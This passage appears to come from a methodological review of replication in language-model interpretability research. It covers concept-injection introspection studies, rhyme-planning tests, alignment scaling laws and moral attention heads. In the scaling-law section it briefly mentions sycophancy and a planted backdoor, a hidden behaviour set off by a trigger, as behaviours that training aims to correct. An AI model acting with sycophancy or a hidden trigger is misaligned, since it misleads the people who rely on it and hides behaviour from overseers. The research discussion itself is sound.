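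Qwen2.5 72B counts as a failure in one study and a success in another. Singh and colleagues found that it almost never reports an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found an accuracy of 55% with no added text, but 79 to 94% with any of five added texts, including one about gardening. The two teams also injected the vector at different points, so the prompt may not fully explain the difference.

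Singh and colleagues found the basic effect in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, and to a large extent in Gemma 3 27B, so some form of it exists outside Anthropic's models. But no team fixed one protocol in advance and ran it on a random sample of model families, so nobody can estimate from these results how many models have the ability.

#### Where the teams disagree

One possible explanation is that an injection simply makes the model more likely to say "yes". *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that this fully explained the yes-or-no results in Llama 3.1 8B. Lindsey and the two other replicating teams that checked found little or no such shift on questions whose answer was obviously "no". Lederman and Mahowald did find a narrower bias. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received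 one itself. Even at a layer and strength where its own detection rate stood out, 29% of its replies claimed that it felt as though it had hands.

Hahami and colleagues asked the same Llama model which of ten sentences they had altered, and it was right up to 88% of the time, though only when they made the change in an early layer. A bias towards "yes" can't explain this result, because the model had to name a location.

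Researchers also dispute what the model detects. Lederman and Mahowald argue that it detects something unusual without identifying the concept. When Qwen named the wrong word, that word was "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the injected concept. Correct answers also tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones, as if the continuing injection had gradually pushed the model towards the right word.

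Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more specific information in the activations near the end of their Qwen model. With the most favourable prompt, these identified several of nine concepts at least 86% of the time, though never cats or bread. The researchers accept Lederman and Mahowald's objection that a trace of the concept can persist without the model recognising it as injected. Prompts that improved detection also improved identification, but they did not find this link in the two larger models.

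Singh and colleagues doubt that the models detect injections specifically. They added trials in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept and nothing was injected. The models often reported an injected thought on these trials too, and couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart when offered both as answers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a circuit that would fit this account, in which some features respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress other features that make the model answer "no" by default.

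Part of the disagreement is about how to define introspection. Zou and colleagues count detecting an internal disturbance as introspection if the report depends on it in the right way, while Singh and colleagues also require the model to represent the state as its own.

Random vectors are a sharper test, but the results conflict. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, models located random vectors less often than chance. Rubin and colleagues used equal numbers of random and concept vectors, so their model's overall accuracy of 89.6% means it located random vectors at least 79% of the time. They injected the vectors much earlier in the model, at four times the typical size of its activations, and a disturbance that large may be easy to locate whatever its content.

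The most negative result comes from *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026), which tested eight open models from seven families, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. The models' answers scored 0.5007 at distinguishing real changes from sham ones, where guessing scores 0.5. Ferrara also showed that any advantage over guessing was smaller than 0.0015, which is much stronger evidence that the ability is absent than a non-significant result would be. A model trained to report such changes scored close to 1 on the same test, so the test could detect the ability.

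Model size alone can't explain the conflict, because Zou and colleagues and Hahami and colleagues studied models with only 4 to 12 billion parameters. Ferrara's main figure averages over many trials and models, whereas most of the positive studies tuned the layer and strength or report their best ones. The questions also differed. Qwen2.5 7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence was lower after a real change and distinguished the two cases with a score of 0.647. That resembles Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' finding that a signal in the later layers fades just before the output.

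### Rhymes, scaling and moral judgment

A replication can reproduce an effect without reproducing the explanation that made it interesting. A team at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Features for a possible rhyme were active at the line break before the line began, and the rhyme changed only when the team replaced them there. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested this on seven combinations of four small open models and six tools for extracting features.

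Jacopin split the claim into three parts: the intervention works at only one position, that position is the line break, and the model holds a plan there. The first part held in all seven combinations. But the effective position was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyming word, and the intervention was strong enough to change the text in only two of the combinations. Random features also had their greatest influence there, so the location is weak evidence about planning.

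The activations at the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme. Even when Jacopin replaced all of them with those from a poem with a different rhyme, the rhyme changed in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. If the criterion had been "one effective position", this would have counted as seven successes out of seven. A plan for replicating a mechanism has to state which observation would distinguish that mechanism from the alternatives.

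Jacopin doesn't claim to refute the original. The open models are hundreds of times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the method for finding features favours ones that directly produce a word. The seven combinations also cover only four models from three families.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, repeated an analysis on a second series of models. The study asks how much training it takes to bring an unwanted behaviour below a fixed level, and how that burden $B$ grows with model size $N$:

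$$B(N) = a N^{\alpha}$$

An exponent $\alpha$ below 1 means that the burden grows more slowly than the model. In a preregistered pilot on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, $\alpha$ was −0.05 for false answers and 0.48 for risky stated preferences. At 0.48, a model 144 times as large needs about 11 times as much correction. For sycophancy, $\alpha$ was 0.89, which counted as undetermined under Canale's rule. The result for a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, was also undetermined. When a plan allows for undetermined results, researchers don't have to call every result a success or a failure.

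The two clear results held again in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, though the result for stated preferences depended on the smallest model. Canale calls Qwen3 a second family, but Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 both come from Alibaba, so this is closer to a test on related models than on unrelated ones. The replication also leaves out models above 14 billion parameters, where the conclusion is least secure because the exponents in Qwen2.5 rose towards 1 at the larger sizes.

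In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) kept examples, rather than models, out of the search. They used 73 pairs of phrases to find the ten attention heads in each of 14 models that most affected its moral judgments. They then wrote new pairs, some about morality and some about other standards, such as manners or prudence. Before running any model on the new pairs, they wrote down their hypotheses, planned analyses and how they would interpret each possible outcome. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers used a rule fixed in advance to choose which pairs to keep.

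The heads were not specifically moral. Their share of the total effect was about the same on moral pairs as on pairs about other standards (ratio 1.00, confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). When the prompt left out the word "morally", the ratio was 0.90. Without the plan, a ratio near 1 could have been mistaken for a failure to find anything, but Liga and colleagues had already said what it would mean. They also report that heads look more specifically moral when tested on the pairs used to select them.

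The pattern held in all 14 models, but these are two versions each of seven models from three families, so they are not independent. If they were, the result would be compatible with the pattern holding in as few as 81% of models. Counting each family as one observation lowers that figure to 37%.

### Objections and newly released models

Trott's complaint that nobody has defined a representative sample of language models also applies to a confirmation set. The percentages above assume a random draw, so the team has to write its own list of eligible models and draw families from it at random. The list then shows readers which models the result covers. Extending the result to other models takes a further argument.

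Closed models are a harder problem because a finding from open models may fail in the systems that matter most, and an outsider can't check. A developer could run an outside team's frozen code on its own models and publish every result without sharing the weights. Unless a developer does this, neither success nor failure in open models can establish whether the finding holds in closed ones. Jacopin therefore treats the poetry result as a limit on where the original finding applies.

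Replication takes less compute than one might expect. If the imagined team reuses its rule in twenty new models and asks 50 questions at each combination of 32 layers and five strengths, it needs about 160,000 replies, twice as many as the original search. If it uses Hundia and colleagues' shortcut and tries only three layers per model, it needs about 16,000, including the final test. Some experiments need even less compute. Jacopin ran everything on one consumer graphics card, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoided most of the computation by reading the probability of "yes" directly instead of sampling many replies.

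A team with a limited budget for the final test should spend it on more models rather than more questions per model. If it divides $N$ questions equally among $M$ independent models, the variance of the estimated average effect is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of results from one question to the next. Only $M$ reduces the first term. With $\tau = 10$ points and the imagined team's level of noise, 500 questions put to one model leave a typical error of about 10 points. The same 500 spread over ten models leave about 4.

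Models released after a team fixes its plan make a natural confirmation set, because nobody could have tuned the method on them. The plan might commit the team to testing the next ten open models above a certain size, with at most one per developer. Setting the number in advance prevents the team from stopping early after a run of successes.

New models aren't fully independent of the search, however. Many are successors to models in the search set, and their training data may include the original paper. This is a particular concern for concept injection, because the text that changed the models' answers in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. A model trained on that paper might answer differently for that reason alone. A method may also fail in new models because models have changed since the search. Testing some older models that the team never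 used would help separate that explanation from selection in the original study.
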